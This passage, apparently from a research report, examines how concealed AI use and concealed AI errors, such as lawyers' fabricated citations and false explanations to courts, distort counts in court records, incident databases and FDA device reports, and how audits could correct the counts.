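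One of those figures counts people and the other counts pull requests, so the gap between them isn't a rate of concealment. Contributors to other scientific software disclosed AI use in their pull requests about ten times as often, with a median of 4.56%. All eight of those projects had a template with a question about AI, compared with three of the 11 quantum projects. Asking directly may well help, but disclosure varied more within each group than between the two.

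Many coding tools add a signature to the commits they help write, so a missing signature may reflect a setting rather than a decision. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) examined 14,300 commits that mentioned AI and found that developers explicitly credited the tool in 80.5% of those involving Claude and 9.0% of those involving Copilot. Differences in users' honesty are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that one popular code editor changed its default for adding Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases.

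Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could identify AI commits without AI agents' signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the signatures and trained detectors on what was left. AI agents had signed about 6% of the commits in the test. Of the commits the best detector flagged, only 33% had originally had an AI signature. Some of the others may have been AI commits that nobody had signed.

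Some programmers leave out the signature because a project's rules forbid it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that, among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting AI and 3.5% required it. The maintainers of the Python library Requests allow AI but order contributors to remove its co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line", according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). Under the definition used here, a contributor who follows this rule isn't hiding anything from the maintainers, but a researcher counting signatures would record the work as human-written.

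The software project Deno does not penalise contributors for using AI, but its maintainers reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. The economic models support this kind of rule, though suspicion is a weak basis for a penalty when detectors are so unreliable on code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer of a media player who closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, judging it probably AI-generated. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion, and there was no way to tell from the commits who was right.

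## Court cases and official inquiries into AI errors

Judges have punished lawyers for AI errors since 2023, and they usually publish their reasons. An order may record what the lawyer first said about a false citation, what the lawyer said later, and the penalty. Court files are therefore good evidence of how lawyers behave after someone finds a mistake in a filing they signed.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

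In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline, and his two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to draft papers opposing its motion to dismiss. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, counts nine cited cases that did not exist. The lawyers hadn't realised that a chatbot could invent cases, and when the court asked for copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had tried to obscure where the cases came from. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth when first challenged.

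In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It listed 2,203 cases in October 2026, more than half of them (1,264) from that year (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). By late November the total was 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

During 2026, though, the number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Still, it is a change from February, when Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*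 that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

Some of the decline could be because errors have become harder to notice. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support. Anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but they have to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it. If AI tools now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more, fewer errors will reach the database even if lawyers file as many as before.

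### People with no licence to lose

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. By Elrod's count, the database included 239 cases in February 2026 in which a U.S. lawyer was at fault.

Courts also sanction people who represent themselves. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered a husband and wife who had relied on invented authorities to pay the other side's legal fees, according to California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). But people without lawyers have no licence or clients to lose. They also lack access to the commercial databases in which lawyers look up cases, and often don't know that AI can invent a case, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They may file a false citation without hiding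 anything, because they learn that it is false only when the other side objects. These cases make up much of Charlotin's total, but the lawyers' cases are better evidence about concealment.

### A lawyer's changing account

In the *Fletcher* case, a man said that an identity thief had taken out a car loan in his name. The trial judge ordered the man's lawyer to pay about $33,000 in the other side's fees for suing without a proper investigation. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, signed the reply brief in the appeal against that order.

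The appeal succeeded, but the judges had noticed 16 fabricated quotations in her brief and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. In one of them, the brief claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a sanction when it had upheld one. In December 2025 they ordered her to explain whether and how she had verified the brief. Her account changed as the questions became more specific:

1. She first wrote that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". She did not mention AI.
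2. When the judges asked which versions, she named six online services. The judges could not trace the false quotations to four of them. The other two were generative AI products.
3. When they asked directly about AI, she said that she had used it, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

The judges didn't believe Hersh. They concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief, that she had not checked it, and that she had probably also used AI to write her answer to the court. They fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

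Hersh said she learned of the errors from the court's order, and the judges had no reason to doubt her. She therefore does not seem to have concealed a known mistake while the appeal was pending, but she did hide the cause of the errors by giving a false account of it. She did not break a disclosure rule by leaving AI out of the brief. The Fifth Circuit had considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had checked its output, but had decided that existing rules were enough.

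A judge in another case had also warned her in June 2025. He found that she had acted recklessly but didn't fine her, and said he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. The mild sanction didn't deter her, though one lawyer's record can't show whether a harsh one would have.

### A correction that left out the cause

Hersh was answering judges who already suspected AI use. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the lawyers corrected their brief before the other side complained.

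Mike Sethi's firm represented three people seeking asylum. The brief he signed cited two cases that never existed, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers didn't mention this in their answer. Both sides then asked the judges to decide the appeal without a hearing, but the judges refused. Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the false citations while preparing for the hearing.

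Sethi asked the court to let him correct two "typographical errors". He replaced the invented cases with real ones that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, but neither supported the points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that someone might have. He also revealed that somebody not yet licensed to practise law had written the brief, and that no lawyer had read the cases in it.

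Sethi and Rounds said they hadn't suspected AI because their firm banned it. The judges thought the ban irrelevant, since typing errors could not have turned the real citations into the false ones, which had different names, volume numbers and pages. The judges inferred that the two men had picked the most similar real cases to hide the source of the errors.

The judges suspended both lawyers from practice before the court for six months. *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication* reports that each man also had to pay $2,500 and send the order to his clients, opponents and the judges in his pending cases, and that for two years every lawyer at the firm must declare under oath whether AI helped with a filing. The judges wrote that they were not punishing the use of AI, because a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing false citations, whatever produced them. They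 added that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use in their first correction and apologised.

The economic models predicted this kind of partial admission from people for whom admitting AI use is itself damaging. Sethi and Rounds could not give a full account without admitting that staff had broken the firm's own rule and that no lawyer had checked their work. If the judges had accepted the correction, the file would have shown two typing errors and no AI incident.

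The timing also fits the models' prediction that people report when discovery has become likely, since the correction came only after the judges had insisted on a hearing. But lawyers reread their briefs before a hearing, so Rounds may not have found the mistakes until then.

The Ninth Circuit now expects a lawyer who files material invented by AI to do more than correct the citation. The lawyer must immediately tell the court and the other side, describe the error and explain how it came about, which in effect means attributing the error to AI. Sethi fell short of this in another case, where he replaced two invented citations and called them only "errors".

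### One brief, two signers

Judges often write that honesty would have earned a lighter sanction, but nobody can observe what that sanction would have been. A brief whose two signers responded differently to its errors allows a closer comparison, because the same judge decides how to treat each signer.

In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a New York lawyer and a local lawyer in Pennsylvania both signed a brief with at least eight false or misleading citations. The local lawyer admitted he hadn't checked them, apologised and took a course on the ethical use of AI. He paid no fine but had to send the ruling to an association of local lawyers as a lesson.

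The New York lawyer paid $4,000. Opposing counsel had questioned one quotation in the brief, and on the same day her firm caught a new law clerk secretly using AI in two other cases. She still didn't recheck the brief, and she filed another a week later. Her failure to recheck also fits the models. After the judge demanded an explanation, she fired the clerk and blamed the short deadline. She also argued that she could reasonably assume a recent law graduate had learned not to use AI recklessly.

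A federal magistrate judge in Delaware also treated the signers of a brief differently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over invented authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

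In both cases, the lawyer who avoided a fine had not prepared the brief, so his smaller role in the mistake may have mattered as much as his candour. The less open lawyer doesn't always pay more. In a California case that Kearney cites, a lawyer who had not disclosed her use of ChatGPT paid $3,000, while her co-counsel, who had signed without the usual checks, paid $10,000.

The clerk's firing and the New York firm's new policy, which threatens immediate dismissal over AI use, give junior employees a strong reason not to report an AI mistake. Sethi's firm also banned AI use, and somebody there apparently used it without telling the lawyers. Kearney thought the clerk should have been trained instead of fired, but he also told the lawyer to circulate her new policy with his ruling.

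### A hundred sanctions compared

Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, examined 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's database, all resolved and all involving lawyers. The seriousness of the original error mattered a great deal, and nearly every lawyer whose error was highly material faced a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common for lawyers who later misled the court, shifted blame or added new errors, and markedly less common for those who promptly admitted the mistake.

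This suggests that American judges already give something like a self-report discount, even though no rule fixes its size. The public summary of the study gives no percentages, so it doesn't show whether the discount is large enough to make admitting an error in a lawyer's interest. Lawyers who confess quickly may also have made smaller mistakes or have better reputations, so judges might have been more lenient with them anyway.

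The database can also make lying look riskier than it is. Suppose ten lawyers promptly admit an AI error, and four of them receive a serious sanction. Another ten falsely blame a typing error. Judges believe six of them, who go unpunished and never enter the database, and seriously sanction the other four. The database would then show serious sanctions for 40% of the honest lawyers and 100% of the liars, although the true rate was 40% for both groups.

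Court decisions can also understate the reward for honesty. A lawyer who withdraws a false citation before anyone objects may never appear in a decision, so the cases where honesty helped most are probably missing. Nobody knows which of these two gaps is larger.

### The prosecutor's unfinished draft

The US Justice Department has investigated one of its own lawyers over a false explanation for an AI error. The lawyer, Rudy Renfer, was defending the Department of Defense in a dispute over health benefits in federal court in North Carolina. In December 2025 his opponent, a retired Air Force colonel, told the court that Renfer's brief contained fabricated quotations. Renfer replied in writing that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*.

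At a hearing in March 2026 he changed his account, saying he had overwritten and lost an earlier version, "felt panicked", and had AI rewrite it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026). He also announced his resignation. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that he had knowingly submitted a brief containing fabricated quotations. It cited his lack of candour as one reason such conduct would ordinarily justify serious sanctions.

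The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, published a summary of an inquiry that matches these events but doesn't name the lawyer. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the office found that the lawyer had knowingly and intentionally breached his duty of candour by blaming a mistaken draft, and had made false and misleading statements at a hearing about his AI use. The office referred the matter to the unit that reviews professional misconduct.

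The office published another summary the same day, about a lawyer who had uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform against department policy. That case is closer to hidden AI use than to a hidden error, and the summary indicates that the department detected an upload rather than learning of it from the lawyer.

Neither the court nor the inquiry seems to have established why Renfer gave the false explanation. His panic explains why he turned to AI, but he may have misled the court out of fear of a sanction, embarrassment, or both. The same uncertainty applies to Hersh, Sethi and Rounds. All of them faced possible punishment, and there is no comparable group of lawyers who could admit AI errors without risk. The cases therefore show signers misstating the cause of AI errors under threat of punishment, but not how many would have told the truth without the threat.

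### Whether sanctions deter false citations

Rodriguez reviewed federal decisions on lawyers who had cited material invented by AI and concluded that sanctions have failed to deter others. Judges were inconsistent, with some imposing no sanction and individual fines ranging from $250 to $7,500. He argues that such penalties are ineffective because lawyers save enough time and money by skipping the checks to outweigh them. Liu and colleagues, who found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, also call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied".

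A rising number of cases is weak evidence that punishment fails to deter errors. Deterrence can work while the count goes up, if AI use grows faster than the error rate falls. If lawyers file three times as many AI-assisted briefs and the share containing a false citation halves, the number of bad briefs still rises by 50%. AI use has been growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

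Courts have also started to check filings more closely. Kearney's own staff found most of the errors in *Lifetime Well*, and the judges in *LNU* went back through the firm's other briefs. When judges check more citations, the number of recorded errors rises even if lawyers are being more careful.

The fall during 2026 is no better as evidence that sanctions work. Penalties got harsher that year. In June a judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers, on both sides, from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. But the decline had begun by then, and decisions come months after the filings that prompt them. Hersh's sanction, for example, came about five months after her brief. So many of the lawyers in the second- and third-quarter cases must have filed their papers before the June orders.

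Better AI is a plausible explanation, though progress before 2026 was uneven. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were false. The share fell to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document. If Charlotin is right about the cause, the decline must come mostly from later models or from tools that check citations.

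Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be a better test of deterrence. Both groups benefit from improvements in AI, but only lawyers risk suspension. If sanctions deter, cases involving lawyers should fall faster than cases involving self-represented people, after adjusting for how much each group uses AI. Lawyers can buy better research tools, which would complicate the comparison, but those tools also make errors. Demir cites a test in which commercial legal research products gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, and the clerk in *Lifetime Well* had used tools of this kind.

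### Removing the safe harbor

Among the changes Rodriguez proposes to Rule 11, the federal rule under which lawyers certify their filings, is removing its safe harbor for material fabricated by AI. Under the safe harbor, a party that wants sanctions over a faulty filing must now send its motion to the other side and wait 21 days before giving it to the judge. If the other side's lawyer withdraws or properly corrects the filing in that time, the motion cannot go to the judge.

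The safe harbor gives little protection when a judge finds the error first. Judges can demand an explanation on their own initiative, as Kearney did, and appeals courts have separate disciplinary powers, which the Fifth and Ninth Circuits used. Removing the safe harbor would mainly affect cases where the opponent finds the false citation and asks for sanctions.

There is a good argument for removing it in those cases. A lawyer who skips the checks risks little from an opponent's motion, because the lawyer can end the motion by withdrawing the filing. By then the opponent has already spent time and money looking for cases that don't exist. Rodriguez also wants judges to have more freedom to make the lawyer pay for that harm.

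But the change would also affect a lawyer who has just received such a motion. Suppose the sanction for a false citation is $5,000. With the safe harbor, withdrawing the paper brings no sanction under that motion, while defending it risks the full $5,000. Without the safe harbor, and with no discount from the judge, the lawyer faces $5,000 whether they withdraw the paper or defend it. The lawyer then has reason to claim a typing error if there is any chance the judge will believe it and lying carries no extra penalty. In the terms of the earlier model, reporting the error no longer costs less on average than hiding it.

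Judges could restore much of the incentive by going easier on lawyers who withdraw promptly, as many apparently do already. They could also punish false explanations more heavily, as the Ninth Circuit did. But a lawyer would then have to guess how lenient a particular judge will be, whereas under the current rule the lawyer knows what to expect.

Lawyers who have reason to correct an AI error may still not correct it properly. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, opponents told the court that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the lawyer responsible, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, admitted using AI and filed a corrected version. According to Brinsa, he had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. A safe harbor that accepted any correction would have protected him, so someone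 also has to check the correction.

### The errors that courts never see

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He warns that it doesn't cover all fake citations. An error is included only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision.

The number of cases depends on what is counted and over what period. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Not all of them involved lawyers. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could from a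 mother's interviews, and was later removed from frontline duty. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October by including suspected cases and covering a longer period.

Trackers can also overcount by including cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Charlotin lists some of these, and Newsroom America reports that another tracker includes *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska case in which the lawyer denied using AI and the court didn't establish that AI was used.

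The omissions are probably the larger problem, and some of the cases show signs of them. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers raised neither of the invented cases. The judges found five more citations to nonexistent cases in two of Sethi's briefs in other appeals, and noted that their list was not exhaustive. In *Lifetime Well*, opposing counsel flagged only one of the eight bad citations. Opponents have a strong reason to look for such errors, so if they often miss them, a lawyer who discovers one after filing has a fair chance of avoiding detection by staying silent.

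None of the lawyers described here is known to have found an AI error and kept quiet about it without being caught, because judges can't write about errors they never learn of. Court records can therefore show that people lie about AI errors after someone else notices them, but not how many errors people hide before then.

An audit could recover some of the missing cases. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of briefs and see how many of the false ones had ever come up in court. Liu and colleagues tested AI tools for this kind of checking. The best, built on GPT-5, caught 84% of the false citations in their test set, but its scores imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so people would have to verify them. Newer models should do better. But even a perfect audit couldn't show whether a lawyer had kept quiet about an unreported false citation or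 never noticed it.

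## How hidden use and hidden errors distort measured AI failure rates

An AI failure rate is the number of errors divided by the number of times people used AI. Court records and incident databases include some of the errors but usually not how often people used AI. Because concealing AI use and errors lowers both recorded numbers, the measured rate can be too low, too high or, by chance, about right.

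### A worked example

Suppose the staff of a large organisation produce 10,000 documents a year with AI help, and 5% of them, or 500, contain a serious error. Staff declare their AI use for 4,000 documents. Errors are equally common in declared and undeclared work, so 200 are in the declared documents and 300 in the others. The organisation records half of the errors in declared work as AI errors. In undeclared work it records only 5%, because somebody has to find the mistake and work out that AI was the source. Its log therefore contains 115 of the 500 errors, 100 from declared work and 15 from undeclared work.

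The organisation then adopts a punitive rule. Staff check their work more carefully, and the true error rate falls to 4%, or 400 errors. But they now declare AI use for only 2,000 documents, and only 20% of the errors in those documents reach the log. The log gains 16 errors from declared work (20% of 80) and 16 from undeclared work (5% of 320), for a total of 32.

Recorded incidents have fallen by 72%, while true errors have fallen by 20%.

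The rule could also have made the work worse, for instance because people who hide their AI use can't ask a colleague to check the output. If the true error rate had risen to 6%, the log would have contained 48 errors, still 58% fewer than before.

| | Before the rule | After, if the true rate falls to 4% | After, if the true rate rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted documents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
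| Documents with declared AI use | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| True errors | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| Recorded errors in declared work | 100 | 16 | 24 |
| Recorded errors in undeclared work | 15 | 16 | 24 |
| All recorded errors | 115 | 32 | 48 |
| Recorded errors per declared use | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Recorded errors per actual use | 1.15% | 0.32% | 0.48% |

A manager who sees only the log can't tell whether work has become safer or people are hiding more, because the log doesn't show what share of errors gets recorded. A log of 32 errors is consistent with a true error rate of 4% if the organisation records 8% of errors, 1.4% if it still records 23%, as it did before the rule, and 6% if recording has dropped to about 5%.

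If only the true error rate had changed, the log would have shown 92 errors. The lower error rate therefore accounts for 23 of the 83 missing entries, and hiding accounts for the other 60. Much of this hiding can happen without anyone covering up a mistake. The organisation seldom traces errors in undeclared work to AI, so if staff had stopped declaring their AI use, the log would have fallen from 92 to 56 even if the organisation had kept recording half of the errors in declared work.

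### Choosing a denominator

The last two rows of the table use the same errors and give very different rates. The number of actual uses is the correct denominator, yet it gives the worse answer, 0.32% instead of 1.6%, when the true rate is 4%. The missing uses had been partly cancelling out the missing errors. The relationship is:

recorded rate = true rate × (share of errors recorded ÷ share of uses counted).

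Before the rule, the organisation recorded 23% of errors and counted 40% of uses, so it measured the true 5% failure rate as 2.9% (5% × 0.23 ÷ 0.40). The measured rate is accurate when the organisation records the same share of errors as it counts of uses, even if it misses most of both.

AI looks safer than it is when people hide errors more successfully than they hide use, and more dangerous when they hide use but the errors come out anyway. Suppose the documents are court briefs, and opposing lawyers find 250 of the 500 errors and trace them to AI whether or not anyone declared it. With 4,000 declared uses, the recorded failure rate is 6.25%. If declared use then drops to 2,000, the rate doubles to 12.5%, although the tool is no less reliable. Fear of punishment could therefore give AI a worse reputation than it deserves in a field where mistakes are easy to find.

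The denominator also depends on what counts as one use. A lawyer might send a chatbot 30 prompts while writing one brief. If every document in the example took that many, the same 500 errors would be 5% of documents but less than 0.2% of prompts. Comparing a software company's per-prompt rate with a law firm's per-document rate therefore doesn't show which tool is better.

People who declare their AI use may also be more careful than people who don't. If 3% of declared documents and 6.3% of undeclared ones contained an error before the rule, the overall rate would still be about 5%. But an employer who checked only the declared documents would measure a rate of 3%, even if they found every error in them.

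### AI incident databases

Researchers often use public collections of incidents to learn how often AI fails across society. The best known is probably the AI Incident Database, which covers events in which AI harmed someone or nearly did. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents it contained in May 2024. Anyone could submit an incident, but nobody had a duty or an incentive to do so. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, and one of them had submitted 23% of the total. If that person had stopped for a year, the count could have dropped sharply even if AI failed just as often. Most of the leading sources were American and British news outlets.

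The AI Incident Database added the case of Heather Hersh, the lawyer whose account of her brief kept changing, about seven months after she filed the brief. An editor created the entry, *Incident 1453* (2026), in April 2026 from a Reuters story and three articles on legal sites. It dates the incident to December 18, 2025, when the judges ordered her to explain the brief. Anyone using these dates to test whether a new penalty reduced errors would be tracking when courts issued orders rather than when lawyers made the mistakes.

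The case reached the database because judges wrote about it and journalists noticed. So public punishment can add entries to a news-based database while discouraging people from reporting errors to their employers. The database's count could rise even as people hide more errors elsewhere.

The number of incidents also differs from the number of errors because the database's editors group similar cases under the first one as "variants". Judging by the incident number 1453, the database had probably reached roughly 1,450 incidents of every kind by April 2026, while Charlotin's list of court cases alone contained more than 2,200 that October. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) treats the counting of repeated failures as an unsolved problem. If one model invents the same court case for 40 lawyers, a database could reasonably record one incident or 40.

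Sidhu and colleagues also found that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition requires actual harm. If a doctor caught a wrong dose in an AI-drafted prescription before the patient took it, the error would count in the database but not under the OECD definition. Aviation and other mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but they found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Near misses are also the errors that the person signing off on the work can most easily correct without telling anyone.

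The OECD's monitor finds incidents by grouping news stories from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Because it relies on news stories, it can't find a mistake that a nurse corrected without telling anyone.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which builds on the AI Incident Database, uses a language model to classify incidents. In early testing, the model agreed with human experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other. It labelled the main cause of Hersh's case as "Human". That is defensible, since she signed the brief without checking it, but a researcher who kept only the incidents labelled as caused by AI would lose a case in which judges found that AI had drafted a substantial portion of the brief. The tracker also has no known developer for almost half of its incidents,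 so it is a poor basis for comparing companies, and MIT acknowledges that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

### Reports on medical devices

Medical devices have a more formal reporting system. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

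Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the FDA's adverse event reports on medical devices. The FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* warns that the reports can't show how common an event is, because some events go unreported and the agency doesn't know how often people use each device. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* adds that the reports alone can't establish what caused an event.

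*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. That is about 1.1 reports per device, but the ratio doesn't account for how many patients each device examined, which could be ten or ten million. The number of devices is also growing. The FDA had authorised 1,357 by December 2025, according to HealthDay (2026), but that total doesn't measure use either.

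Two product types, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, though in their own breakdown the four largest product types produced only 82%. They don't treat a high count as evidence of a bad product, because its manufacturer may just be more diligent about reporting. Ranking companies by these reports could therefore penalize those that report honestly.

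Some reports that look like AI failures were something else:

- A glucose monitor user got a wrong reading from an expired test strip.
- A heart scan gave a false all-clear because of a human analyst's mistake, not a fault in the software.
- The only two reports classified as deaths concerned patients whose deaths the reports did not attribute to the device.

A low number of reports can be just as misleading. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two, but both described emergency alerts that had not reached the right people.

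The data are also poorly suited to testing whether clinicians conceal errors. A researcher would want to know who reported each event and where it happened. But 73% of the AI reports didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for devices in general, and none of the AI reports gave the location.

Researchers also disagree on the total. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 devices, about 5% of the devices it covered. Babic and colleagues counted roughly twice as many events. The two studies selected different sets of devices, and the count also depends on how researchers match reports to products. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched by manufacturer and device name, and classified problems using a scheme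 that puts AI systems and ordinary programs in a single software category.

Some AI errors can't be recognized from a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. The device is wrong about the group, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to file a report, because some patients with an 80% chance of disease will be healthy. Changing the punishment for errors would not reveal this failure. To find it, someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes for many patients.

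### Deciding whether AI was the cause

In *State v. Smith*, 322 Neb. 892, 913–14 (December 4, 2026), the Nebraska Supreme Court addressed a brief in a criminal appeal that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked the citations properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations had come from, because a lawyer has to verify them whether or not AI was involved.

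Axis Intelligence's tracker of language model failures included the case among its 48 documented incidents. The entry accurately summarised the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that find false citations without establishing their origin. Newsroom America could not determine whether software or a human editor had made the mistake.

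Leaving out every case in which a lawyer denied using AI would cause the opposite error, an undercount. In March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dismissed another appeal, *Prososki v. Regan*, over false citations that the opposing side attributed to AI. Legal AI Governance lists it as an AI case but notes that the lawyer denied using AI. According to Divorce.law, a legal marketing site that cites a local television report, he later admitted in an affidavit that he had used it. If that is right, a tracker that accepted his denial would have missed a real AI error.

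If a tracker counts only cases with an established AI origin, a lawyer can keep an incident out of the count by denying that AI was involved, but if it also counts disputed cases, it will include some lawyers whose denials are true. A tracker could instead publish both totals. With 40 established cases and another eight disputed, it would give a range of 40 to 48.

Researchers could also count every nonexistent citation, whatever its cause. Lawyers who blamed a typing error would then not change the count. To estimate how many of these citations came from AI, researchers could use briefs filed before ChatGPT's release as a baseline. Suppose one citation in 10,000 was nonexistent then and ten in 10,000 are now. About nine of the ten would probably be due to AI, although nobody could tell which nine. Changes in how many people represent themselves, or in the legal databases they can search,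 would make the estimate less certain.

### Audits and tool logs

A random audit is the most direct way to find errors that nobody reported. In the worked example, even a small audit would expose the gap between logged and actual errors. Suppose an auditor checked 500 randomly chosen documents after the punitive rule took effect. The auditor would expect to find about 20 errors at the true rate of 4%, but only one or two if the log's 32 errors were all the errors in 10,000 documents.

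Measuring the improvement is much harder. The organisation would have to check roughly 6,700 documents from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%. Most employers couldn't afford to check that many contracts or medical notes, but it may be practical for citations because software can help.

An audit also lets the organisation estimate the share of its errors that it records. Suppose the auditor checks 2,500 documents and finds 100 errors, and only eight are already in the log. The organisation is then recording about 8% of its errors. If a similar audit before the rule found that it recorded 23%, the manager would know that much of the apparent improvement came from missing reports.

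The auditor will again miss hidden AI use unless they sample from all the organisation's documents, including those whose signers declared no AI use. The resulting error rate covers all work, with or without AI. If that rate falls, clients are better off, but the auditor still can't tell how often AI fails without knowing which documents involved it. Auditors also miss errors, so one who catches 80% of them will report a true rate of 4% as 3.2%. The organisation can estimate the auditor's miss rate by planting known errors in the sample.

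Tool logs can supply the missing count of uses, but without better error detection they can make AI look safer than it is. An employer that provides a chatbot can count the documents or conversations it helped with, whatever staff declare. In the example, the employer would count 10,000 uses instead of 2,000. Dividing the 32 recorded errors by 10,000 would lower the measured error rate from 1.6% to 0.32%, even further from the true rate.

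Automated monitors detect some failures, but people reported 38.3% of incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite. Monitors can probably detect a service that stops responding more easily than a false but plausible sentence in a legal brief. Logs also leave out private accounts, and staff who know that their employer reads the logs may move to a personal chatbot or, like the freelancers in Almog's experiment, use AI less.

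Chat logs can occasionally reveal a hidden error. If a lawyer cites a case in a filing, asks a chatbot the next day whether the case is real, and never corrects the filing, the log is evidence that the lawyer at least had doubts. An audit would find only the false citation. But reading such conversations is intrusive, and an employer that uses them to discipline employees will probably find fewer of them.

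Anonymous surveys are better for finding out what people knew. An employer can ask staff how many AI errors they found in finished work last year and how many they reported, using indirect questioning if staff might be afraid to answer. The answers could help separate hidden errors from unnoticed ones. They don't give a failure rate, because a survey counts people and what they remember, not documents. The 56% of employees in the Melbourne survey who said they had made mistakes because of AI might each have made one mistake in 1,000 documents or one in ten.

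### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many errors are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch and later checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose staff have reported 60 errors, clients have complained about 50, and 15 errors are on both lists. Staff had therefore reported 15 of the clients' 50, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all errors, their 60 reports imply a total of 200:

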